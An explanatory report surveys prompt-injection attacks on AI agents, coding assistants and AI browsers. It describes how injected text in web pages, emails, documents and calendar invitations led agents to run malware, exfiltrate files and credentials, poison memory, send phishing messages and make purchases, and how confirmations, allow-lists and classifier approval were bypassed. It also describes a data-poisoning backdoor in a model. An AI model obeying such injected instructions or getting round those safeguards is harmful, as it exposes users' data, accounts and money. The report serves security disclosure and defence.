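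There is stronger evidence that developers don't apply lessons from one product to another. Codex leaked mail through a Google Form three months after PromptArmor published the same attack on Superhuman. The problem also returns when products display text in new places. In May 2026, Willison described a leak in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that could email its own user without approval. Images in those emails loaded when the user opened them, which could leak download links to the user's files.

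These reports do not show what proportion of new products had the flaw. The table leaves out any product whose developer blocked outside images before launch, because researchers had nothing to report. It also depends on which products people tested. Rehberger made seven of the first eight reports, and security companies, which sell protection against such attacks, made most of the later ones. Measuring how often developers repeat the mistake would require testing every assistant released in a given period and publishing all the results, including the passes.

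## Agents that operate computers, write code or act as personal assistants

Refusing to load outside images closes one route by which data can leak from a chat application. An agent that can run commands on a computer has many more such routes, and it can also delete files, change settings or install a program that keeps running after the agent has finished. Developers cannot block all of these actions without removing what makes the agent useful, so they usually have the agent ask for the user's approval before a risky action. Most attacks on these agents have used an action that did not require approval. Rehberger calls it an "AI kill chain" when an injected instruction reaches a confused deputy whose tools run without approval.

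### A web page gets Claude to run a program

Anthropic released computer use for Claude as a public beta in October 2024. It lets Claude look at screenshots, move the mouse, type, and run commands directly in the operating system. A few days later, Rehberger tested whether a web page could make Claude install malicious software, and described the result in Embrace the Red's *ZombAIs*.

Rehberger put the injected instruction on a web page that Claude opened in Firefox, with a link to a program he had prepared. Claude could use a Linux machine without approval. In his first attempts, it rejected the download address as untrusted, but a simpler version of the page worked. Claude clicked the link, didn't find the file in the download folder and searched the disk for it. It then made the file executable and ran it. The program connected to Rehberger's server, from which he could control the machine.

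The page had not asked for any of the steps between the download and the launch. Claude worked them out itself, as it would have for its user. This fits the prediction by Greshake and colleagues that better models would make attacks easier, because an attacker has less to plan when the agent can finish a task despite obstacles.

*Indirect Prompt Injection of Claude Computer Use* (Martin, 2024), published for the security company HiddenLayer on 24 October, describes a more destructive case. An injected instruction led the agent to delete all the system files. Anthropic's sample version ran in a container, a separate Linux environment on the user's computer, so the deletion would have destroyed the container but probably nothing else. A user who gave the agent direct control of a computer would not have had that protection.

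Anthropic made no fix in response to Rehberger's report. It closed the report as "informative" because its documentation already warned of the risk, according to Rehberger's (2025) conference slides, *Agentic ProbLLMs*. The same attack worked without adaptation on another developer's coding agent, OpenHands. When Rehberger used it in August 2025, OpenHands also installed and ran the program, as Willison (2025) noted in *The Summer of Johann*.

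### What Operator asked before acting

OpenAI's Operator, released as a research preview in early 2025, worked only in a web browser. Before launch, OpenAI invited outside testers to try prompt injections on it. Some of them built mock websites, databases and emails, because OpenAI had advised them against tasks that could cause real harm. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, which reports the company's tests and the known risks, acknowledges that such tests may miss the worst cases. The company gave this as a reason for starting with a limited group of users.

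As safeguards, Operator told users to watch certain tasks, asked them questions in the chat before some actions, and showed a separate confirmation screen before others, such as moving to a new site. afadeev's *Exposing Prompt Injection in AI Browser Agents* describes the chat questions as inconsistent and often too vague for users to know what they were approving. OpenAI also monitored web traffic for signs of prompt injection, but according to the trade site GBHackers, this monitoring often intervened only at the last step of an attack.

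By 17 February 2025, Rehberger had found a way around the confirmations. The injected instruction was in a GitHub issue, which anyone can usually add to a public project. Operator's browser kept logins between sessions, so it was still logged in to the user's Hacker News account. Operator opened the account page, copied the user's private email address and entered it in a text box on another page. According to Willison (2025), no confirmation appeared because Operator asked before submitting a form, but this page sent the text to a server as Operator typed it.

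Operator asked for confirmation before clicking a button, but in this attack typing alone was enough to cause the harm. To catch it, Operator would have had to ask before entering private information on any page, and people use such an agent largely to fill in pages for them. Rehberger's assessment in Embrace the Red's *ChatGPT Operator* began from the three sources of risk in OpenAI's system card: a malicious user, a model that makes a harmful mistake, and a hostile website. OpenAI had therefore identified the threat he used, a hostile website, but its safeguards covered most but not all of the ways to carry out such an attack.

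### Fifteen products in one month

In August 2025, Rehberger published 29 posts under the title "The Month of AI Bugs". The posts, listed in Embrace the Red's *Wrap Up*, cover 15 named products. Most are coding agents, which read a software project's files, edit them and run commands to test the result. Some, such as Claude Code, run on the programmer's own computer, where they can often reach passwords and unrelated files. Others, such as Devin and Google's Jules, run on a cloud machine and can reach whatever the user has connected to it.

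Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025) states that every coding agent Rehberger reviewed had flaws. This is better evidence than a collection of individual reports, which could leave out products he examined and found safe. However, he chose the products himself, and the flaws differ greatly in severity.

Injected instructions reached coding agents through material that programmers handle every day, including web pages, GitHub issues and pasted bug reports. In one test, instructions on a web page led Devin to make its own machine reachable from the internet. Willison concluded from Rehberger's report that Devin had no protection against prompt injections that run commands.

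Claude Code asked the programmer before running a command, except for a short list of commands that Anthropic considered harmless. Some of these look up domain names, and a lookup eventually reaches a server run by the domain's owner. An injected instruction could therefore make Claude Code send a secret to an attacker by including it in the domain name it looked up. As with the lists of allowed image domains, an entry that looked safe could leak data. Rehberger reported the vulnerability on 26 May 2025, and Anthropic fixed it by 6 June.

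The same attack worked against Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant. Amazon's list also included a file-search command that could start any other program, so allowing the assistant to search for files also allowed it to run anything. Amazon fixed that flaw in 12 days.

GitHub Copilot needed approval to run commands but not to edit files in the project, one of which held its own settings. An injected instruction made Copilot switch on automatic approval for every tool, after which it could run any command on the programmer's computer. Two other researchers reported the same flaw, and Microsoft fixed it on 12 August 2025. Rehberger found similar flaws in Amp and in Amazon's programming application Kiro.

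These flaws have dependable fixes. A developer can shorten a list of commands or require approval for changes to settings, and neither fix depends on what the model does. Rehberger made this point in December 2025 when an audience member asked about rewording the attacks, according to heise online's *39C3*. But a fix may miss a second way to the same file. Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026), a security vendor's digest, describes research in which hidden text on a web page made Kiro rewrite a settings file and start a program of the attacker's choice. Amazon fixed that flaw in July 2026, almost a year after Rehberger's post about Kiro.

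No reliable figure exists for the share of the August 2025 flaws that developers fixed, and Rehberger's list doesn't include a total. When he announced the series, some developers had fixed flaws within days, while others had ignored him for months or stopped replying. Willison, who read the first 15 reports, found an "alarming number" still unfixed after the 90 or 120 days that Rehberger had allowed. Heise online reported that developers had fixed many of the flaws by December, and that Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon were among those that responded.

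Willison thought that fixing most of the open cases would seriously reduce the tool's usefulness. The examples fit this view. Anthropic could remove a few lookup commands from a list with little inconvenience to users, but Jules had unrestricted internet access, and programmers need an agent that can download other people's software.

### Injected text that spreads between projects

For the last post of his series, Rehberger came close to building the worm that Greshake and colleagues had forecast. His AgentHopper starts with a project containing an injected instruction. When a programmer asks a coding agent to work on it, the agent runs Rehberger's program, which adds the instruction to other projects on the computer and uploads them to GitHub. When another programmer downloads one of these projects and opens it with an agent, the instruction spreads further.

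AgentHopper's text held separate instructions for Copilot, Amp, Amazon Q and Kiro because the agents had different flaws. Rehberger limited the spread to demonstration projects and made each copy require his approval. He called AgentHopper a virus because a person has to open the infected project each time it spreads, but pointed out that it could become a worm in companies where agents examine new code automatically.

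Many projects now run coding agents in automated workflows. In August 2026, researchers at the Black Hat security conference presented attacks on workflows that used Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex. According to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026), the injected instruction came from a single GitHub issue. The agents had access to project credentials, and the effects included running the attacker's commands, stealing those credentials and tampering with software that other people would install.

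Expert Insights' *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* explains two of the flaws. Google had tried to withhold secrets from programs that Gemini CLI started, but those programs could read them from the agent's own process. Codex ran in two stages that shared a folder. In the first stage, an attacker could get it to write a file of instructions. The second stage, which had more permissions, then loaded that file as trusted. Copilot had a similar flaw, in that the agent could write to a file that controlled its later behaviour.

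All three companies released fixes. Google redesigned how its agent decides what to trust, OpenAI split the stages into isolated jobs, and Anthropic issued several patches. eSecurity Planet warned that organisations with similar settings might still be exposed.

### When a classifier gives the approval

Programmers who have to approve dozens of commands an hour eventually stop reading them. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore added modes in which a classifier model sorts actions into safe and risky, lets the safe ones run and pauses on the rest. Anthropic later made its version, "auto mode", the default in Claude Code.

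In July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, attacked coding agents that were checking whether someone else's software was safe, a task for which companies advertise them. They put the injected instructions in the source code of the library under review. The agents had ordinary installations with automatic approval switched on, and they ran the attacker's program on the user's computer. The versions tested included Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and Codex with GPT-5.5 (The Hacker News, 2026).

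An agent is particularly exposed to prompt injection during a security review. The user asks it to read all of the code they suspect, so untrusted text makes up most of the model's input. The agent may follow an instruction in a comment that a human reviewer could easily ignore.

On 26 August 2026, Rehberger attacked Claude Code's auto mode running the newer Opus 5. Claude Code downloaded an archive, unpacked it and ran code that looked harmless but loaded a hostile file from the archive. In a few runs, according to Willison (2026), auto mode blocked the agent's attempt to stop the harmful program.

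The reported success rates are imprecise because each comes from only five runs. Crosley (2026), in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, gives the counts as three successes in five for the main attack, and three and four in five for two versions of a variant. Three in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Anthropic had commissioned an evaluation of the same model and mode that found no successful injections in 72 scenarios, each run ten times. Rehberger's attack was not among them, so both results can be correct. It would still be wrong to conclude from the evaluation that auto mode stops prompt injection, because attackers can try scenarios outside those 72.

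### Claude Cowork and a folder of loan documents

In January 2026, Anthropic released a research preview of Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work that can use folders on the user's computer. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* described an attack on it.

In the demonstration, the injected instruction was in a Word document that the user had found online and uploaded. The document was disguised as a "skill", a file of guidance that helps Claude with a particular kind of task, and its formatting made the instruction practically invisible. The user had connected Cowork to a folder of confidential property documents and asked it to analyse them with the skill. Cowork then uploaded the largest file to the attacker's account at Anthropic, where the attacker could ask Claude questions about it. The file contained financial figures and parts of social security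 numbers.

Cowork did not ask the user for approval. It ran its commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that blocked connections to almost all domains but allowed Anthropic's service for developers. The injected instruction supplied the attacker's access key for that service, so the connection was allowed and the file went to the attacker's account. PromptArmor's attack on Superhuman that month worked the same way, with Google Forms in place of Anthropic's service.

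PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, for the main demonstration. In a separate test, it used a hostile integration guide to get Opus 4.5 to send out customer records, even though that model resists prompt injection better.

Rehberger had reported the flaw in Claude's chat application before Cowork existed, and Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) dates the original finding to October 2025. While promoting Cowork as a way to organise one's desktop, Anthropic advised users to keep sensitive files away from the agent and to watch for suspicious actions. Willison thought it unfair to expect this of people who do not program. In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user would have had to expand the details of a command and understand them to notice the upload.

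After the publication, Anthropic said it was updating the virtual machine, according to *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026).

### Memory poisoning

Many assistants save notes about their users, such as contacts, habits and unfinished tasks, and the software adds these notes to the model's input in later conversations. In memory poisoning, an injected instruction causes the assistant to save the attacker's text as one of these notes, so closing the conversation does not end the attack. The text can reappear weeks later, alongside notes the user presumably wanted the assistant to keep.

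Rehberger used a web page to make ChatGPT save an instruction to its memory. In later conversations, ChatGPT fetched new instructions from a GitHub page that the attacker could edit at any time. The attacker could therefore keep directing ChatGPT even though it had read the original web page only once. Greshake and colleagues had previously shown this only in an assistant of their own. Rehberger extracted data through an image on a Microsoft domain that OpenAI's address check approved and where anyone could rent storage. OpenAI has blocked that method. Rehberger's August 2025 series includes a similar attack on the programming application Windsurf.

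In July 2026, researchers tested memory poisoning by email. They connected an agent to a victim's inbox and sent it messages from their own account, which passed the normal spam filters. In more than half of cases, the agent saved the attacker's instructions to long-term memory without telling the user, according to The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026). The rate includes every case in which the agent saved the instructions, and the harm depends on what the agent later does with them.

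*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) quotes a much higher success rate, 98.2%, for an attack called MINJA. That rate measures a different kind of attack, in which the attacker plants false memories by sending queries to the agent. A stranger who writes to someone's personal assistant has to rely on the assistant to read the message and save the right part.

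Chu's review of 116 papers also found no benchmark, or standard set of tests, for attacks that take effect in a later session. The review leaves out most conference talks and company reports, so it may have missed some private testing. Even so, a low attack success rate does not measure resistance to memory poisoning if the test ends with the conversation.

### Four results in July 2026, one of them prompt injection

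The Next Web grouped the email study with three other results from about the same ten days and argued that all four had the same flaw. Only the email study involves prompt injection.

Manifold Security found that any other extension in the user's browser could make Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, read the user's mail, documents and calendar. Claude for Chrome starts certain built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it did not check whether a person had made the click. Another extension could therefore start these tasks with a fake click, without giving the model any text to obey. Unlike prompt injection, this flaw can be fixed completely, because an ordinary line of code can check whether a click came from a person. According to Adversa AI, Anthropic received the report on 21 May and the attack still worked on 7 July.

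Katie Paxton-Fear and two colleagues at the security company Semgrep altered a freely available model so that it wrote code with a hidden security hole. They did this using ten manipulated training examples, in about an hour and for less than £75. This is data poisoning, which happens before the model reads anything for a user, so removing every hostile web page and email from its input would not help. The Next Web's claim that the model behaved properly in all four cases is hard to accept here, since the fault was in the model.

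In a survey that involved no attacks, PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors, which link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail and Slack, and found that 931 changed within six weeks. Providers added 1,686 tools to existing connectors. Dropbox's connector grew from 8 tools to 24, and four of the new tools could destroy data. Such additions expand what an injected instruction can make an agent do. If a user connected Dropbox when the agent could only read and add files, a malicious email that arrives after the update could get the agent to delete them.

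## AI browsers and the loss of separation between websites

OpenAI's Operator worked in a browser on OpenAI's servers, so it could use only the accounts its user had logged in to there. An AI browser puts the agent in the user's own browser, which may already be logged in to a mailbox, a bank and a shop. OpenAI did this with ChatGPT Atlas, according to Zenity Labs' *Exploring the Risks of ChatGPT’s Atlas Browser*. Atlas and Perplexity's Comet are complete browsers with an agent built in. Google and Microsoft have added agents to Chrome and Edge, and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome is an extension.

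### What the same-origin policy prevents

The same-origin policy, which dates from 1995 according to the University of Washington, stops one website from reading or changing another's pages in the browser. It is the main reason people can safely keep a bank account open in one tab while visiting an unfamiliar website in the next.

An origin is the combination of a web address's scheme (http or https), host name (such as www.example.com) and port number, which most addresses leave out. Two pages have the same origin only if all three match. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some examples. Two pages in the same folder of www.example.com share an origin, but the http and https versions of a page do not, and neither do www.example.com and example.com.

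The same-origin policy applies to scripts, the small programs that web pages run in a visitor's browser. The browser labels each script with the origin of the page that runs it, and each page's data with that page's origin. When a script tries to read some data, the browser refuses access if the two labels differ. An attacker's page therefore can't read the balance on a bank's page, whether the two pages are in separate tabs or one is displayed inside the other in a frame, as advertisements often are.

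The policy doesn't restrict the user. Someone who copies an account number from one website and pastes it into another has chosen to move it, so the browser allows this.

An agent also copies and pastes, but it is a program, and text on a web page can influence what it copies. Wang and colleagues explain how this gets around the policy. When the agent reads a page, the software adds the content to the session record that it passes to the model, and the content is still there when the agent moves to another website. If the second website contains an injected instruction to type the earlier content into a text box, and the agent follows it, the data crosses from one origin to the other. No script requested the data, so the browser never compared any labels. It registered only typing, which it would also allow from the user.

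Wang and colleagues compare the injected instruction to a script that runs on the agent. A real script on the attacker's page can reach only that page's own origin, but an injected instruction gives the attacker access through the agent, which can reach every website where the user is logged in.

Researchers tested five AI browsers and six language models, mostly on artificial web pages. All the browsers broke the policy that separates websites at rates the researchers considered significant, and some violations involved no attacker. For example, a user might ask the agent to summarise a page and enter the summary in a text box there. If the page contains a frame from another website, the agent may include the frame's content in the summary and so reveal it to the outer website. Using artificial pages kept real people's data out of the experiment, but the results can't be used to estimate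 how often such violations happen in ordinary browsing.

Wang and colleagues also built a version of the policy for agents. Their software labels whatever the agent reads with its origin and passes the label on to any text the agent writes from it. Before the agent enters labelled text on a website with a different origin, the user has to approve the transfer. This removed all violations in their benchmark and made the agent about 2% to 6% slower. The system still depends on the user's judgement, and a user who asks an agent to compare prices and book a trip might have to approve many legitimate transfers.

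Data can also leave the browser without reaching a second website. Trail of Bits, a security company, points out in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) that an AI browser sends page content to the servers that run the model, where the user no longer controls it.

### From a Reddit comment to the user's mailbox

The best-known early demonstration came from Brave, a browser company that was developing its own agent. Its researchers found a flaw in Comet while comparing their design with existing products. They reported it to Perplexity on 25 July 2025 and published it on 20 August, according to Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security*.

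The injected instruction was in a comment on Reddit, hidden behind a tag that conceals spoilers. The user opened the discussion and clicked Comet's button for a summary. The agent then did the following:

1. It opened the user's account page at Perplexity and read their email address.
2. It used the address to request a one-time login code from Perplexity.
3. It opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and read the code.
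4. It posted the address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment.

The attacker could read the reply and use the code to take over the user's Perplexity account, even though the user had only asked for a summary.

The agent could read the Perplexity page and the mailbox because it used the browser as the user would. A script on Reddit could not have read either, because their origins differ from Reddit's. The attacker didn't need a server to collect the data, because Reddit displayed it publicly. All three websites were well known, so a list of suspicious domains would not have stopped the attack.

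Perplexity introduced a first fix two days after the report, but it was incomplete. Brave's tests on 13 August suggested that a later fix worked. After publication, Brave found that Comet was still vulnerable to this kind of attack and reported it again.

Chaikin and Sahib questioned why an agent should be able to open a mailbox and send messages when the user only wants to know what people are saying on Reddit. They proposed separating agent browsing from ordinary browsing so that users could not start it by accident. Brave had a commercial interest in criticizing a competitor, but the argument is sound. Reading a page requires far less access than booking a flight, and Comet used the same powerful agent for both.

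Other researchers soon found more weaknesses in Comet. In October 2025, the security company LayerX described an attack it named CometJacking, in which the attacker put the instruction into a web address. According to aicentral's *Open Sesame!*, the attack made Comet send out data from services the user had connected. A disclosure in November described a programming interface that let Comet control the user's computer without asking for permission, which increased the damage a prompt injection could do. Perplexity disabled the interface after publication.

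### The first attacks on Atlas

OpenAI launched Atlas on 21 October 2025. Two days later, *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* (Nolan, 2025) reported warnings that attackers could turn the browser's agent against the user.

OpenAI had restricted its agent more than Perplexity had restricted its own. According to OpenAI's help page, which Futurism quoted, the agent could not download files, install extensions, open files on the computer or use saved passwords. It also needed the user's approval before using a logged-in account. These restrictions ruled out some attacks that had worked on computer-use agents, such as getting them to download and run a program. But to be useful in a browser, the agent still had to read untrusted pages and act on websites.

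Within about a week, LayerX showed how an attacker could use Atlas to plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory, as eWEEK's *ChatGPT Atlas Vulnerability Turns AI Browser Into Weapon* (2025) reported. The attack used cross-site request forgery, the older web attack after which Rehberger had named his plugin attack. When a logged-in user clicked a malicious link, the browser sent ChatGPT a forged request to save the attacker's text. The text followed the user to other devices because ChatGPT's memory is tied to the user's account. Rehberger's earlier memory attack had to get the model to save the instruction, but this forged request saved it directly, and the model only read it later.

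Particle News summarised two other early findings. The security company NeuralTrust found that Atlas's address bar could treat a disguised web address as a request from the user. This gave the attacker's text the user's authority before the model processed it, so better training would not address the cause. SPLX, another security company, showed that a website could send AI agents a different page from the one people see, so a user who checked the page afterwards would find nothing suspicious.

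The same summary reports that LayerX tried 103 web attacks and found that Atlas blocked only 5.8% of the malicious pages. That test measured protection against phishing, where a false website tries to deceive a person, so it doesn't give an attack success rate for prompt injection. In an earlier LayerX test of 100 phishing pages, Comet stopped 7%, compared with 47% for Chrome and 54% for Edge. Perlov and Warburg (2025), in *LayerX Finds that Perplexity’s Comet Browser is Up To 85% More Vulnerable*, credited LayerX's own browser add-on with 98% accuracy. LayerX, which belongs to Akamai, has since launched a product for protecting AI browsers, as Eshed (2026) explains in *LayerX Announces The First Dedicated Solution for Agentic Browser Protection*. These interests are a good reason to be cautious about LayerX's comparisons between products, though they don't make the demonstrations wrong.

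### Seven AI browsers at the University of Washington

In a more independent comparison, *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, university researchers Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven AI browsers in late January and early February 2026. They assumed that some prompt injections will succeed and examined what the agent could then reach. They built test websites and asked each agent about the pages, the frames inside them and the user's other tabs.

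The table gives some of Roesner and Kohlbrenner's results. Atlas has two rows because its agent mode and ordinary chat had different access.

| AI browser | Reads frames from other websites | Reads other websites' tabs | Reads passwords shown as dots | Types into pages at the user's request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary chat | No | Through chat memory | No | After permission to switch to agent mode |
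| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | If logged in | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | No | In Auto Browse mode |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | No | Yes, except passwords |

Four products could both read frames from other websites and type into pages: Atlas in agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet. The data theft that Roesner and Kohlbrenner studied requires an agent with both abilities. In this attack, the user asks the agent to summarize a page that contains a frame from another website. An injected instruction makes the agent include the frame's content in its summary and type the summary into a form, which then submits itself to the attacker.

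The researchers got this attack to work on Atlas both when the outer page stole content from a frame and when a frame stole content from the outer page. The second version is more dangerous, because websites with private data usually prevent other websites from displaying them in a frame while the user is logged in. Advertisements are designed to appear in frames on other websites' pages, so a malicious one could try to steal content from the page around it, such as the user's email.

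In a simple test, Roesner and Kohlbrenner told each agent to do what the page instructed. Atlas complied, but Gemini, Claude and Comet refused. The researchers had no working prompt injection for those three, so they showed only that an attack could cross between websites if an injection succeeded. They were not trying to write sophisticated injections, and others had already published successful ones against these products.

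Even the Atlas result is disputed. The researchers call it a full proof of concept, but OpenAI declined their report because it did not contain a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. The study provides much stronger evidence about what each agent can reach than about how easily a stranger can take control of it.

Some differences between the products come from the software, and others may come from the model's training. Firefox gives its agent only the text of the outer page, and only when the user clicks a button to summarise it. An injected instruction could distort the summary, but the agent has no access to frames or other tabs and can't type anything. The cause is less clear for Atlas's ordinary chat, which sometimes included text from frames in early experiments but consistently left it out in later ones. If the model has access to the text and has learned to ignore it, a better-written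 attack may get the model to use it. The researchers often couldn't tell from the outside which explanation applied.

The table could also make one restriction look stronger than it is. Comet did not read tabs belonging to other websites, but in Brave's demonstration it opened Gmail itself. Keeping an agent out of existing tabs gives little protection if it can load the same pages using the user's logins.

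The researchers also worried about Claude for Chrome's ability to insert a script into a page and run it there, even inside a frame from another website. The extension could do this because it had permission to access every website. The browser treats such a script as part of the page and gives it the same access as the page's own code. Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated this with their own instructions to Claude. An attacker with control of this ability could do more than copy text or fill in forms.

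They also found that several agents mixed up information from different websites in their memory of past conversations. When asked which animals a fictional Alice liked, Comet combined answers from several test pages. A false page could add its own answer without any injected instruction. Suppose a user visits a website that imitates their bank and lists a false phone number. The agent may detect the deception at the time, but weeks later it could give the user that number because its memory no longer shows where the number came from.

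Gifts from Microsoft partly funded the study, and Microsoft's Edge was among the safer products. The study doesn't seem biased towards the company, though, since Edge was also the only browser whose agent freely read tabs from other websites. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommended that people avoid AI browsers until developers worked out a better design.

### A calendar invitation opens local files

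Ordinary browsers also separate websites from files on the user's computer. A person can display a local folder by typing its address, but a website can't open the folder on its own. Comet's agent could open the folder because it could go to any address available to the user.

Zenity, which sells security products for AI agents, demonstrated the consequences of losing this separation on 3 March 2026. It named its attack PleaseFix after ClickFix, in which an attacker tricks someone into carrying out a harmful action on their own computer. In PleaseFix, the attacker tricks the person's AI agent instead (Help Net Security, *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you*, 2026).

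The attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation that looked normal at the top and had an injected instruction further down. The victim asked Comet to accept the invitation. According to Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, the injected instruction led the agent to the attacker's website, which directed it to the computer's files. The agent searched the folders and read a file containing credentials. It then loaded a web address with the file's contents added to the end, as ChatGPT had done in Rehberger's plugin attack three years earlier.

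In one version, Comet showed a warning after it had sent the data. In another, the agent worked in the background and gave no warning. The user saw the meeting being accepted, as requested.

A second attack used the password manager 1Password, which many people install as a browser extension. If the extension was unlocked, anyone using the browser could operate it, including the agent. Zenity got Comet to steal individual passwords and to take over the entire account. The researchers found no flaw in 1Password itself.

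The researchers prepared the invitation using two of their own Google accounts, one as attacker and one as victim, and revised it until it worked reliably. Zenity Labs noted that an attacker can rehearse this way as often as necessary. The real victim then receives only the finished version. An agent that resists most first attempts may therefore still be vulnerable to an attacker who has practised on another copy of it.

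Perplexity received Zenity's report on 22 October 2025 and rated the flaw critical. After several attempts, it fixed the flaw with a rule in the browser's code that blocked the agent from opening local file addresses. Researchers bypassed a version of the fix released on 23 January 2026, according to Particle News. Zenity confirmed on 13 February that the original attack no longer worked.

Zenity's later overview, *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, lists two ways around the block and argues that closing one route leaves the underlying behaviour unchanged. That is true, but the block is still useful because, like the fixes for coding agents, it works without depending on the model, provided that it covers every way of writing a local address.

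### Zenity's demonstrations at Black Hat

On 5 August 2026, Zenity presented a larger study at the Black Hat security conference. It covered more than 20 issues in products from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity, according to Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam*. The attacks began with ordinary content such as an email, a calendar invitation or a social media post.

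In the attack on Claude for Chrome, the victim asked for a summary of their inbox, which contained one malicious email. The injected instruction used the ability to run scripts inside other websites, which Roesner and Kohlbrenner had warned about. The attack copied the victim's mail and shared their entire Google Drive with the attacker. It also took over Slack and X accounts by requesting new logins or password resets and waiting for the codes to arrive in Gmail, according to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*. Mailboxes are particularly valuable targets because anyone who can read one can often get into the owner's other accounts. Zenity says the attack worked even in the mode where Claude is supposed to ask before acting.

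LayerX had already attacked the same extension in May 2026. Claude for Chrome trusted any script that ran on Anthropic's website claude.ai, including scripts that other browser extensions had put there. An extension with no special permissions could therefore instruct Claude to share a confidential document or summarise private mail. Anthropic released a patch, but LayerX got around it within three hours, according to aicentral. Manifold Security's false clicks, published two months later, also exploited a failure to check who was giving the order.

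Zenity's other attacks reached programs on the victim's own computer. Developers often run tools that open in a browser but only on the same machine, so they may not protect them with a password. Comet could open these tools, and an attack through one of them gave the attacker control of the computer. Zenity reports the same result for Chrome with Gemini through a programming notebook, and says its attack on Edge caused the agent to damage a database. Google and Microsoft had tried to block their agents from these local pages, but Zenity bypassed the restrictions.

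Another attack planted false entries in the browser's history. When an agent later consulted the history, it took the entries as facts about the user. The effects again depended on what the user had access to. Gemini deleted servers in the victim's Amazon Web Services account, Edge leaked the browsing history, and Atlas gave the attacker access to a private GitHub project. The false entries remain until the user clears the history, so the method resembles memory poisoning, although the attacker writes to the browser's history instead of the assistant's memory.

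### Atlas sends messages and buys a tablet

Zenity's account of Atlas is the most informative about defences because Atlas had several. In the first demonstration, a user asked the agent to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in a post on X. A comment under the post sent Atlas to the attacker's website. Following an instruction injected there, it went to WhatsApp and sent a phishing message to everyone in the user's contact list. The messages came from the user's real account, so the recipients had good reason to trust them.

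Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* describes three classifiers that OpenAI used to protect WhatsApp users in its Atlas browser. One looked for suspicious pages, another looked for injected instructions, and a third checked whether the user really meant to act on a sensitive website. OpenAI also instructed the model to ask before sending a message. The researchers got past all of these protections, and Atlas continued to send WhatsApp messages while its own display marked the site as sensitive.

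In the second demonstration, the agent opened Amazon, put a tablet in the basket and changed the delivery address to the attacker's, but it would not place the order. Zenity tried for a couple of days to make it do so and failed, because OpenAI had blocked the action in code.

The researchers then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order, and Rufus bought the tablet with the victim's payment card. Rufus was another confused deputy. It carried out a clear request from a logged-in customer's browser, with no instruction injected into Rufus itself. Atlas had not broken OpenAI's rule, which covered only a button and not orders placed through Rufus.

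Zenity Labs concludes that developers should rely on fixed limits in code instead of classifiers, which an attacker can mislead. The evidence supports much of this, since classifiers failed repeatedly while the purchase button and the eventual block on local files withstood direct attempts to bypass them. However, a fixed limit covers only the action its programmer anticipated, and a browser agent can act on millions of websites that its developer has never seen. Zenity also argues that there is no bug to patch in Atlas, because reading pages and acting on them is the product's purpose. That applies to the general problem but not to every finding, since a developer can stop an agent from opening local files without rebuilding the browser.

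### Which product resisted best

Reports from the conference disagree about which product did best. Gulf News named Atlas. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* named Chrome with Gemini, because the researchers couldn't interfere with the user's local files and had trouble sending the agent to a malicious address. Its reporter was also impressed that Google had fixed every flaw Zenity reported.

Zenity's publication calls Atlas "the most hardened agentic browser we have tested". The judgement about Chrome is that of SC Media's reporter, and it fits poorly with Zenity's claim that it gained control of a computer through Gemini, which would normally include access to files. SC Media got some other details wrong, such as describing the Amazon purchase as an Xbox. According to Zenity, Rufus bought a tablet and mistakenly called it an Xbox.

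"Most hardened" refers to the number and strength of the safeguards. Zenity's account of the Atlas attacks includes no attack success rates, so users can't tell from the ranking how likely an attack is to succeed in each browser. It is quite possible that Atlas had the strongest protections when Zenity tested it and that Google made the best repairs afterwards.

Zenity benefits from the attention because it sells the kind of protection it recommends, and it announced $125 million in new investment in the week of the conference. But independent tests by Roesner and Kohlbrenner and by Wang and colleagues support its main point about the same-origin policy. Artem Chaikin, who found Brave's original Comet attack, also spoke at Black Hat. According to Aviatrix, he reported that Opera's AI browser, Comet and Atlas were all still vulnerable to injected instructions in web content.

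### OpenAI closes Atlas

OpenAI shut Atlas down on 9 August 2026, four days after Zenity's talk and less than ten months after the launch. It had announced the closure before the conference and gave product reasons. The company was moving the agent's functions into the ChatGPT desktop application and a Chrome extension.

An extension still works inside the user's own browser. According to aicentral, OpenAI had already released one for its coding agent Codex in May 2026, which could access several tabs at once and view pages as the logged-in user sees them. Gulf News reported that OpenAI told reporters the protections it had added to Atlas that year also applied to browsing in the newer ChatGPT application.

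## How soon after launch the first public demonstration comes
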